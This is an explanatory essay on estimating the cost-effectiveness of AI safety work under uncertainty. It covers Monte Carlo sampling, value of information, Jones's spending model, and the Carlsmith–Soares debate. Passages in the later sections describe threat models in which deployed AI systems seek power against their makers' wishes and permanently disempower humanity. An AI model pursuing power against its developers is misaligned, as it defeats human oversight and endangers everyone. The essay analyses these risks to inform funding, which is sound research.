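# Evaluating AI safety interventions when the model itself is uncertain

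## Kinds of uncertainty in a cost-effectiveness estimate

A cost-effectiveness estimate in AI safety is a figure for how much a given amount of money or work lowers the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so there is no record of how often a grant or a law has prevented one. Analysts instead build a model in the economist's sense, a few equations that connect an intervention (anything a funder, company or government can do to lower the risk) to its effect. The numbers that go into the equations are uncertain, and the standard way to handle this is to run the calculation thousands of times with different numbers. The equations themselves are also uncertain, and people who assess AI safety work disagree about what to do about that, as economists and planners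 who work on climate change, water supply and defence have long done.

Alignment research, one of three recurring types of intervention, looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, tools for interpreting a system's internal workings, and techniques for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors.

Compute governance means using computing power, especially the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, to influence who builds which AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the tools for doing this into three groups: those that let regulators see AI development, such as an international register of chips; those that direct computing power towards beneficial uses; and those that enforce rules, such as a requirement that several parties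 consent to a risky training run.

Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, run before or after its release. A company or regulator can base a decision on the results, for instance by holding back a system that gives novices real help with biological weapons.

Philanthropic funders need to ask what AI safety work is worth because they could spend the same money on malaria nets. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviewed strategies for setting a bar that a grant must clear. Governments face the question on behalf of everyone, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts present spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of world output, which it judges far too little. AI companies have to divide their chips between serving customers, training stronger systems and running safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety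 Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out which of the first two uses should give up chips when safety research needs more. People choosing a career face the question when they decide whether to spend years working on AI safety.

### The simplest estimate

Four invented numbers are enough to illustrate a cost-effectiveness estimate. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody funds the intervention, say 10 percent. Let r be the share of that probability that the intervention removes, say 0.01 percent. Multiplying p by r gives a one in 100,000 chance that the intervention prevents a catastrophe. Let V be the value at stake, represented here by the 8 billion people now alive. Multiplying V by that chance gives 80,000 lives saved "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways things could go. If the cost C is $100 million, that is 800 lives per million dollars,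 or $1,250 per life.

benefit per dollar = (p × r × V) / C

Each variable depends on further assumptions. The size of r depends on what would have happened otherwise. If another donor would have funded the same research, r is close to zero however good the research is. Some analysts include future generations in V as well as living people, which can raise it by many orders of magnitude. *The Economics of p(doom)* values the stakes by the consumption people could gain or lose. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, moderate risk aversion, and AI that raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, developing such AI is worthwhile in this calculation only if the one-off chance of extinction when it takes over is below 0.28 percent.

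### From single numbers to distributions

The 10 percent figure for p is uncertain. Suppose an analyst thinks p is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 30 percent, and r is equally likely to be 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent. With V and C fixed as before, there are nine possible results, in lives per million dollars.

| | r = 0.001% | r = 0.01% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| p = 10% | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
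| p = 30% | 240 | 2,400 | 24,000 |

The middle result is still 800, but the average is about 4,045, five times as high. Two-thirds of that average comes from the bottom right-hand cell, so it mostly reflects what the analyst believes about that cell.

Real estimates have more inputs, and each can take any value in a range, so no one can write out the table. Analysts can use Monte Carlo sampling instead. A computer draws a value for each input at random from the distribution the analyst has chosen for it, calculates the result, and repeats this perhaps ten thousand times. The results approximate the full distribution, and the analyst can read off an average, a median, or the share of runs that fall below a given threshold. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a public Monte Carlo tool that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk and lets users supply their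 own distributions. Taking a hundred times as many draws cuts the random error in the average to about a tenth, but more draws only give a more exact account of what the chosen distributions and equations imply.

The nine-cell table gives every cell the same weight, which treats p and r as unrelated. They may well be related. If the danger is high because alignment is a hard problem, a research grant probably removes a smaller share of it. In the extreme case, the highest p always goes with the lowest r and the lowest p with the highest r, which leaves three possible results, 800, 800 and 240, with an average of about 613. If instead the highest p always goes with the highest r and the lowest p with the lowest r, the results are 8, 800 and 24,000, with an average of about 8,269. The analyst's beliefs about p alone and about r alone are the same in both cases.

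### What the formula takes for granted

Another assumption about form is that the intervention cannot backfire, meaning raise the risk it was meant to lower. Analysts usually make this assumption by drawing r from a distribution between zero and one. With a one-in-four chance that the intervention raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have cut it, the estimate falls from 800 lives per million dollars to 400. If the chance is the same but the harm is four times the size of the benefit, the estimate is minus 200. Backfire is plausible, because Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance the capability of AI systems, and Sastry and colleagues hold that subtle design details could decide whether a compute policy is "beneficial or detrimental on balance".

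Multiplication is also an assumption. It suits a chain in which every link must hold for the catastrophe to happen, but it suits separate routes to catastrophe much less well. If two independent routes each have a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster, the total risk is 84 percent. An intervention that completely closes one route still leaves a 60 percent risk, so it reduces the total by 24 points, not the 60 that a naive reading would suggest.

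Something similar happens over time, and Gan's model gives a worked case. It tracks a hazard, the probability per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and adds this up over the period in which AI overtakes human experts. If the sum is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan tests a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, with more of the effort early on. In a scenario where the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the policy brings it down to 51. Where the risk is 25 percent, the policy brings it down to 14. In the terms of the simple formula, r is 32 percent in the dangerous scenario and 44 percent in the milder one. Yet working back from those figures, the policy cuts H by a little under half both times. The difference arises because, where hazards are high, a world that escapes disaster in March is quite likely to meet another in June.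 An analyst who drew p and r separately would be pairing numbers that this model does not allow together. (Gan presents the figures as a conditional scenario built on judgments about risk. They are not estimates of the actual probability of catastrophe.)

Finally, the formula leaves out how people react to an intervention. A limit on chips might remove a sizeable share of the risk if every developer carried on as before, but developers have reasons not to. Sastry and colleagues list diversion, evasion and circumvention among the problems for compute governance, along with algorithmic progress that lets developers do more with fewer chips. A government that tightens the rules may also push development to another country. Even a fairly elaborate model can omit these reactions. Gan's model has a single AI company and uses a fixed limit on delay in place of a rival that might overtake it.

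### Four kinds of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in a model whose form the analyst takes as given, such as whether p is 1 or 30 percent. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, meaning which things and causes it contains and how they are connected. Examples include doubt about whether rivals react, or whether there is one route to catastrophe or several.

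The boundary between uncertainty about parameters and uncertainty about the model's form can move. Suppose that in one form of the model nobody reacts and the intervention saves 800 lives per million dollars, while in another rivals speed up and it loses 400. An analyst can write both into a single program with a switch, an extra input that equals one for the first form and zero for the second. If the switch has an 80 percent chance of being one, the average is 560 lives saved per million dollars. The doubt about form is now a number with a distribution, and Monte Carlo sampling handles it like any other. Similarly, allowing r to go below zero turns backfire into a question about a parameter. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, takes a similar approach. It describes a possible future by a choice of uncertain inputs and a choice of the relationships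 between them, and uses a computer to vary both.

Sampling can therefore deal with any structure that someone has written down and assigned a probability, but either condition can fail.

Switching between two model forms doesn't help if the right form is a third that the analyst left out. Model uncertainty is the broader term, covering both structural uncertainty and the chance that every model under consideration is wrong. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) makes a related point about decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. The theory's rules start from a table of available actions and possible states of the world, but it offers only limited advice on how to draw up that table. If the table leaves out the possibility that an intervention backfires, no rule for choosing among the actions can take it into account.

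The other condition fails when nobody can defend the 80 percent. The classic treatment of this problem is Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which reserves "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer covering thousands of houses faces risk in this sense. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists because the situation is "in a high degree unique". An AI catastrophe fits that description, so the probability p counts as uncertainty even though it is a parameter. Knight's distinction is therefore different from the one between parameters and structure.

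Knight also made a concession that people who cite him tend to leave out. He observed that someone facing a single decision turns an opinion into odds anyway, and then feels the same about those odds as about any others. For one isolated choice, he thought it made no practical difference whether the uncertainty was measurable. This gives defenders of sampling some support, but Knight was describing how people behave, which is weak evidence about whether one person's odds should persuade anyone else.

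Lempert and colleagues used deep uncertainty, the newest of the four terms, for situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that relate the main driving forces, the probability distributions for the key inputs, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses nearly the same wording. In the simple formula, the three correspond to its form, the distributions on p and r, and V, though most of the argument over method concerns models and probabilities. Including disagreement goes beyond Knight. If one funder puts the probability that rivals will react at 5 percent and another puts it at 70 percent, their joint decision is deeply uncertain even though neither doubts their own number.

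Helgeson observes that writers use the term loosely, and some extend it to doubt about which actions will be available. They disagree more sharply over whether to use probabilities at all. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's *Deep Uncertainty* counts uncertainty about model structure among the kinds that cannot be treated with probabilities. The switch shows that an analyst can always do the arithmetic, so the claim must be about whether the resulting figure deserves any trust.

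There are five views on that question. Defenders of ordinary practice would keep one model and sample its inputs from ranges wide enough to reflect how little anyone knows. Critics of its priorities would examine the model's structure first, because an unnoticed structural assumption can matter more than any refinement of the inputs. Advocates of model averaging would give each rival model a probability and weight its results accordingly. Planners in the RAND tradition would look for policies that do acceptably well across many models. One such method is Robust Decision Making, which Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes as stress-testing strategies over a great many plausible futures. Others would refuse to publish a single figure, because they think it hides the disagreements a decision maker most needs to know about.

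## The case for sampling parameters in one model

Defenders of ordinary practice accept that the inputs to an AI safety estimate are guesses. They argue that a funder who refuses to write the guesses down still has to choose, and so relies on similar guesses without stating them. Once an analyst has written out a model, someone else can find the line they disagree with, change it, and see how the answer changes. Sampling also shows which guesses affect the result most and how much it would be worth to replace one of them with a measurement.

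### Which inputs matter, and which are worth studying

Variance-based sensitivity analysis is a way of dividing up the spread in a model's results among its inputs. Take again the nine-cell table, where the result depends on p (the probability of catastrophe) and r (the share of it that the intervention removes). Suppose the analyst learned p but not r. Depending on the answer, the average result would be 296, 2,960 or 8,880. The variance of those three averages is 23 percent of the variance of the nine results, so p on its own accounts for 23 percent of the spread. In symbols, with Y for the result and X for an input:

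share due to X = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

If the analyst learned r instead, the average would be 109, 1,093 or 10,933, and the share would be 43 percent. The remaining 34 percent comes from the interaction between the two inputs. Because they are multiplied, a high r matters far more when p is also high. In a model with dozens of inputs, a computer can estimate the same shares by sampling.

Research on an input helps a decision maker only if it could change the decision, even when that input accounts for a large share of the variance. The expected value of perfect information is the average result when someone learns the truth before choosing, minus the average result of the best choice made without that knowledge. Suppose the funder's alternative is a charity that is certain to save 2,000 lives per million dollars. Without knowing r or p, the funder picks the AI intervention, which averages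 4,045. A funder who could learn r first would switch to the charity if r took either of its two lower values. The average over the three cases would then be (2,000 + 2,000 + 10,933) / 3, or 4,978, so learning r is worth about 930 lives per million dollars. Learning p is worth about 570, and learning both about 1,110. If a study could settle r for less than 19 percent of the budget, the funder should pay for the study and then spend what is left.

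If the charity instead saved only 100 lives per million dollars, the AI intervention would beat it on average whatever the value of r. Learning r would then have no value because it wouldn't change the choice between them, even though r still accounts for 43 percent of the variance.

### Jones on how much to spend

The most prominent use of sampling on AI risk is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025). The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

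In the model, one representative person decides how much income to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after T years. Spending more means consuming less now but gives a better chance of living on afterwards. If each of N people spends x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α sets how fast spending removes it. As spending grows, the exponential term shrinks from 1 towards zero, and the risk falls from δ₀ towards (1 − φ)δ₀. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and no amount of spending can increase it. Few people have intuitions about α, so Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would vanish if society spent a full year's GDP on the problem.

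| Input | Baseline | Range sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (ξ) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

All five distributions are uniform, so every value in each range is equally likely. The 180 years correspond to $10 million, roughly the value US agencies place on one life when they write safety rules. The main case gives no weight to future generations.

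With the baseline inputs, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one input at a time, and optimal spending never falls below 5 percent of GDP. It is 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 7.2 percent if spending a full year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk.

Sampling all five inputs together 10 million times gives a mean best spending level of 8.1 percent of GDP, about half the baseline answer. The best spending is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. The one-at-a-time tests did not reveal how often the answer is zero. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile only if ξ × T × W is greater than 1, where W is the value of removing all the removable risk. At the baseline, W is about 0.6 years of income and the product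 is 3. Cutting either φ or ξ to 0.2 lowers the product to 1.2, but cutting both lowers it to 0.48. Sampling all the inputs together includes such combinations, which varying one input at a time misses.

The results depend far more on the choice of ranges than on the number of runs. When Jones lets δ₀ go up to 10 percent instead of 2, mean optimal spending rises to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero optimal spending falls to 12.8 percent. The wider range is hardly extreme, because in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. The 8.1 percent figure is an average across runs, each of which finds the best spending for a society that knows its own inputs. A government has to pick one figure without knowing which inputs are correct, and the average of the optimal figures is generally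 not the best single choice.

Other economists liked the approach. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praised a "simple and transparent analysis" of a question whose inputs are hugely uncertain. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, wrote that the core takeaway "seems incontrovertible", though she noted that Jones does not say who would do the spending. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give the right number, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

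The model is transparent enough that anyone can check the baseline answer by hand, and the answer seems wrong. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life at stake, after allowing for the ten-year wait, at about 120 years of income, so the expected benefit is about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of the cost. The cause appears to be a mismatch of time units in the March 2025 version. The risk function includes ten years of spending, while the other side of the comparison includes only one year of lost consumption. Using the same time unit for both divides the product in the test above by ten, from 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending at the baseline becomes zero.

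Jones's conclusion may still be right. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending starts to pay again once the initial risk passes about 2.4 percent, which is below the median in the survey of researchers. But the case then rests on a higher risk than the 1 percent he presents as sufficient. The 10 million runs could not have exposed the problem, because every one of them used the same equation. (Whether the risk function has the right shape to begin with is a separate question, which critics of the model's structure take up.)

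### Counting research instead of risk

A model of the whole economy is too coarse for a funder choosing between two grants, and ξ, the effect of money on risk, is close to pure guesswork. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models that avoid the second problem by estimating how much research a program produces rather than how much it reduces risk. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of work done now, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of keeping AI systems reliable when they are given deliberately misleading inputs. A professor's year counts as ten units, an engineer's or doctoral student's counts as a tenth of a unit, and each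 year of delay reduces the value of the work by 20 percent.

A toy example in the same work shows the method. A programme with a budget of $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist. Their careers start in two years and last for 58 years. Without the programme, they would have worked on topics of no value to safety. The programme therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 for the group and 58 per million dollars.

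With fuller inputs, the 2023 estimates per million dollars were 340 research years for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a student group at a top university, 19 for a summer course and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, which served high-school students. The estimate for stipends was 18,000 before the modellers accounted for delay, changes in productivity and people leaving the field. Changing the 20 percent discount rate had a large effect on all the totals but usually didn't change the ranking. The exception was the student group, which ranked first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. Although the modellers call their inputs "first-pass guesses", it is still useful to know that a funder choosing between stipends and the summer course could ignore the dispute over the discount rate, unless the student group was also an option.

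To compare the student programmes with funding a single scientist directly, the modellers estimated the value of the latter at 170 research years per million dollars, assuming the scientist had ten times average ability. The Center published its code, and a reader commenting on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked where the tenfold figure was, since every ability setting they could find in the files equalled one. Ability multiplies the result, so without the factor of ten the estimate would be 17, below every student programme except Atlas.

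However, research years can't be compared directly with malaria nets, so a funder who wants to compare them has to assume how much the research reduces risk. A first-year university student tried this in 2026 with an online calculator that converts a career in AI safety research into an equivalent donation to the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The result was about $5 million a year. The student assumed that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the risk of AI catastrophe by 5 percent. That figure was the bottom of a range suggested in an online comment, and the student acknowledged that nobody had ever measured it.

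The student wanted a sceptical estimate and used a 0.75 percent probability of catastrophe, attributing it to Samotsvety, a well-regarded group of forecasters. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate, made in 2022, was 25 percent. The calculator also attributed to the group a forecast of AI timelines that did not exist. The student posted a correction and afterwards endorsed the result only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The result is roughly proportional to the probability, so using 25 percent would make it about 33 times as large.

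This is a fair point in favour of explicit models. A reader found the mistake because the number was visible, and anyone could work out how it affected the answer. Sampling would not have exposed the mistake, though, because an analyst who believed the 0.75 percent figure might have drawn values between 0.2 and 3 percent and thought that range was generous.

### Projects that can do harm

Readers also complained that the calculator did not allow for safety research that makes things worse, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Rethink Priorities had built that possibility into its cross-cause model in 2023. Many analysts account for failure by taking a fixed percentage off the result. The cross-cause model instead randomly determines in each run whether a project succeeds, does nothing or backfires, and records zero or a negative value in the last two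 cases. A donor can then see the average result and how often the money achieves nothing.

For work on existential risk, the average was very hard to estimate. The model drew 150,000 samples at a time, and when Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the average switched between positive and negative from one set of samples to the next. It stabilised only after billions of draws. In the vast majority of samples, the project makes no difference. In a few, it saves a civilisation that goes on to settle other solar systems, and in a few others it causes an extinction. The average depends on those rare cases, and most of all on how long humanity's descendants last and how fast they spread through space, two inputs about which there is almost no evidence.

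More computing power can fix the instability, but it cannot determine where the ranges for those two inputs should end or account for correlations between inputs. The model draws every input independently, and Rethink Priorities warned that if backfire were more likely in the same cases where humanity spreads quickly, the expected value of the work "might turn out to be massively negative". It also described probability distributions as "a questionable way of representing deep uncertainty", and noted that results span too narrow a range when the modeller is unsure which inputs belong in the model.

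Rethink Priorities kept modelling despite these severe criticisms of its own tool. It held that independent draws may be the best available option until someone proposes a specific correlation. It later launched a fund that divides donors' money between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and modelled uncertainty about AI, among other things, to set the shares.

### Whose guesses, and which average

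Independent draws were also central to a 2022 dispute about the probability of catastrophe itself. A model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps that must all happen before AI permanently disempowers humanity. To apply it, a health economist surveyed 42 people, recruited through online forums, about each step. Multiplying one typical answer for each step gave 18.7 percent. The economist then drew an answer for each step separately, so the six could come from different people, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to explain why nobody has detected alien civilisations.

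A single low answer in the chain makes the product low, and a high answer elsewhere cannot offset it, because no probability exceeds 100 percent. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3 percent, and around 5 percent were above 50 percent. The headline figure was 1.6 percent, which the economist took to mean that most experts overestimate the risk by nearly a factor of ten.

The 1.6 percent figure was a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back. The ordinary average of the same results was about 9.6 percent, and several readers objected that only the ordinary average is the probability of catastrophe. One of them pointed out that the risk was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of the results. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent, to the overall probability, which is already more than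 1.6 percent.

The critics were right if the 5,000 results are ways the world might be, each with some chance of being real, which is how the economist had treated them. The geometric mean has a good record for a different task, pooling several forecasters' opinions about one event. The choice of average matters for cost-effectiveness because the benefit of an intervention that removes a given share of the risk is proportional to the arithmetic mean. Using 1.6 percent instead of 9.6 percent would understate that benefit by a factor of six.

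The economist replied that the shape of the distribution mattered more than the choice of average. Suppose a homeowner learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses on the street. The homeowner's house has either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of fire each year, and the sensible first step is to find out who wired it. Insuring against some risk in between would suit neither case. The economist argued that funders should likewise pay to find out whether the risk from AI is low or high. This is the value of information again, and the argument holds whichever average one prefers, provided that the funder would act differently in the two cases.

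A second objection, which was harder to answer, was that the 2022 method mixes respondents' answers step by step. This creates many imaginary respondents who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, while real people tend to be one or the other throughout. Suppose one respondent gives 10 percent for each of six steps and another gives 99 percent. Their overall answers are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent, but mixing their answers brings the average below 3 percent. The economist tested the effect by multiplying each respondent's own six answers, which raised the ordinary average from 9.6 to 17.3 percent and the geometric average from 1.6 to 2.3 percent. The economist thought this distortion was tolerable given that the inputs themselves were uncertain by a factor of ten.

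Other readers pointed out that a chain of six necessary steps favours low estimates, and that a model with many separate routes to disaster would favour high ones. The economist agreed that the question deserved proper treatment, but had kept the form of the model almost entirely fixed and left it for a second essay.

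## The case for questioning the model's structure first

In the second essay, the economist argued that people who estimate AI risk work hard on the numbers in their models but hardly at all on how the models combine them. A result can be no better than the weaker of the two, so past some point improving the numbers is wasted effort. The economist had searched the main online AI safety forums and found many ways to estimate inputs, including expert surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with biological brains, but only one published model with a fully specified structure, the six-step chain used in the first essay.

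The argument for starting with structure is that an error in the model's form makes every run wrong in the same way, as happened with the time units in Jones's equation. By contrast, if an analyst's best guess for an input is wrong, sampling from a wide enough range will still include the right value in some runs.

While teaching model-building in health economics, the economist had seen students neglect structure too. The economist guessed that AI safety analysts did the same because many of them came from charity evaluation, where multiplying a short chain of probabilities nearly always works, and had never needed another method.

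The habit has since weakened but not disappeared. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a set of nine risk models from 2025, uses Monte Carlo sampling and then divides the uncertainty in each total among four factors, but it keeps the form of each model fixed. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list model structure among the unsolved questions in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. They observe that analysts of catastrophic AI risk still disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main inputs.

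### Six steps that must all go wrong

Carlsmith (2021) built the six-step chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's estimate was much too low, and put his own rough numbers into the same six steps.

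| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, very capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that would seek power against their makers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look worth deploying | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
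| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

The table counts against the view that structure matters most. Carlsmith and Soares used the same structure, and their inputs alone put their answers 64 percentage points apart. When both tried a three-step version, Carlsmith's answer moved from 5.1 percent to 4.6 percent and Soares's from 69 percent to 77 percent. (Carlsmith had tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions, so his small change is weak evidence that structure matters little.) By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, and when he tried low and high values for the six inputs, the answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

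Soares thought the argument's multi-step form was affecting the probabilities assigned to its steps. A cautious person hesitates to call anything about the future 95 percent certain. If that person gives every step roughly even odds, a six-step argument ends up at 1.6 percent and a three-step argument at 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5 percent, which lies between those two figures, came mostly from this effect.

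Carlsmith raised the same worry in his original text, along with two others. People may fail to imagine how different the world would look once the earlier steps had happened, and so treat the steps as less related than they are. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps, which makes the product a lower bound, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two to account for that. But he also pointed out that merging steps into a single broad question can hide how many separate things have to happen.

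### When survival needs the long chain

Shortening the chain of conditions does not help if the model attaches them to the wrong outcome. Soares gave an example in which humanity reaches 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Moderate-sounding probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival, which leaves a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Similarly moderate probabilities produce a low risk estimate in a model where catastrophe is the outcome that needs many steps. Soares chose the numbers as an illustration, and they were not his own estimates.

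His later post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) gave a much longer list of things that have to go right. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that builds the first very powerful system must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under pressure, and must not leak its methods to less careful rivals. He put the risk of ruin above 90 percent. He conceded that the items on the list are correlated, since a society competent enough to manage one would probably manage others, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product of the separate probabilities. He was pessimistic because he thought this shared competence was low, and his main evidence was the American response to Covid-19.

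Carlsmith replied to the three-condition example that humanity might survive without all three conditions. For instance, a fairly incompetent research community could still solve an easy version of the problem. He also held that some claims do require many separate things to happen. Someone estimating the chance that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should multiply the probabilities and get a tiny number. It seems right that the modeller has to work out how many separate things a given claim requires, but this takes judgement, and the two men judge differently on AI.

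Whether the chain of conditions leads to catastrophe or to survival matters more to a funder than the total risk. In Carlsmith's form, a programme that made the third step impossible would bring the estimated risk to zero, because catastrophe requires every step. In Soares's example, a programme that made alignment certain to be easy would raise the chance of survival from 22.5 percent to 30, and the other two conditions would still leave a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. The share of the risk that the intervention removes, r in the simple cost-effectiveness formula, is 100 percent in the first case and about 10 percent in the second. Under Carlsmith's form, a funder has reason to look for the link that is cheapest to break. Under Soares's, technical research is worth more if someone else is working to gain time and improve the research culture.

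### Catastrophe and alignment in a race

Neither chain accounts for the order of events. The economist thought this was a mistake, because the order can change the outcome. For example, an AI catastrophe that would have happened in 2060 will not happen if a pandemic wipes out humanity in 2050, or if researchers solve alignment that year. The economist therefore built a model of which event comes first and entered it in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

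The model has three parallel sequences of events. The first follows Carlsmith's steps to a catastrophe caused by AI that humans cannot control, and gives each step a duration as well as a probability. The second leads to a solution to alignment that eliminates the risk of losing control. The third covers other disasters, including asteroids, pandemics, permanent totalitarian rule, and people deliberately using AI to kill or subjugate others. Each of several thousand runs draws its dates from answers to the economist's 2022 survey, and the sequence that finishes first determines the outcome. The economist fixed the probabilities of the steps at their survey averages so that nobody could attribute the change in the result to clever sampling. AI arrives before 2070 in every run because the contest was about that case.

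With the ordinary chain, the survey answers give a 9.8 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. With the race, the same answers give 6.7 percent, which is about a third lower. (The essay once calls the change an increase, but its figures show a decrease.)

The survey dates explain much of the fall. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and alignment in 2060, so alignment always arrives slightly too late in a model that uses only the medians. But individual answers varied a good deal, and the race includes the roughly one fifth of respondents who put alignment strictly before catastrophe. Some of the fall is less comforting, because quite a lot of the missing probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war.

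In the race, any delay also has value because it gives alignment researchers more time. In a chain with a fixed end date, slowing AI down helps only if it pushes AI past that date. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 in the race roughly halved the risk. One year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, although the economist did not trust the model at that level of detail.

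The economist did not claim to have built a better model than Carlsmith's, and listed several ways in which it was worse:

- Alignment research may be short of money or expertise, and extra time would not help with either.
- Alignment may come in stages, while the model treats it as a single event. A rough version with stages moved a good deal more probability from catastrophe to alignment.
- Governments may speed up or slow down alignment research as the danger becomes clearer. Carlsmith's model leaves this out too, but it makes no detailed predictions about dates that such a reaction could falsify.
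- The race is much more complicated than the chain, which makes it harder to maintain and to check.

The race model may also count alignment twice. When Carlsmith gave his third step 40 percent, he remarked that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress, so his number already allows for worlds in which alignment arrives in time. If the survey respondents reasoned the same way, the race model removes those worlds from the risk a second time. The economist tried to prevent this by reserving the chain's alignment step for the case in which alignment takes no work at all, but the respondents may not have made that distinction. The fall from 9.8 to 6.7 percent is therefore good evidence that changing the model's structure can change the answer, but much weaker evidence that 6.7 percent is closer to the truth.

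It is also a small change compared with the fortyfold range Carlsmith got by varying his inputs. If p, the probability of catastrophe in the simple formula, were a third lower, an intervention that was expected to save 800 lives per million dollars would save about 550. A funder should change course only if the best alternative saves between 550 and 800 lives per million dollars.

### Two other forms for Jones's equation

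Jones's model allows a cleaner test, because its form can change while every input stays at its baseline value. Jones did not try either of the changes below. The figures come from solving his equation again after each change. They show how sensitive the answer is, but they are not spending recommendations, because the equation's time units still don't match.

With the baseline inputs, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

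e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The 6.93 measures how quickly ten years of spending removes risk. The 4.23 is 6.93 multiplied by the removable risk (0.005), a discount factor for the ten-year wait (0.904), and the value of the life that remains after it (135 years of consumption). The left side grows with s because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side shrinks as s grows because each further loss of income hurts people more when they have already given up more. The two sides are equal when s is 15.8 percent.

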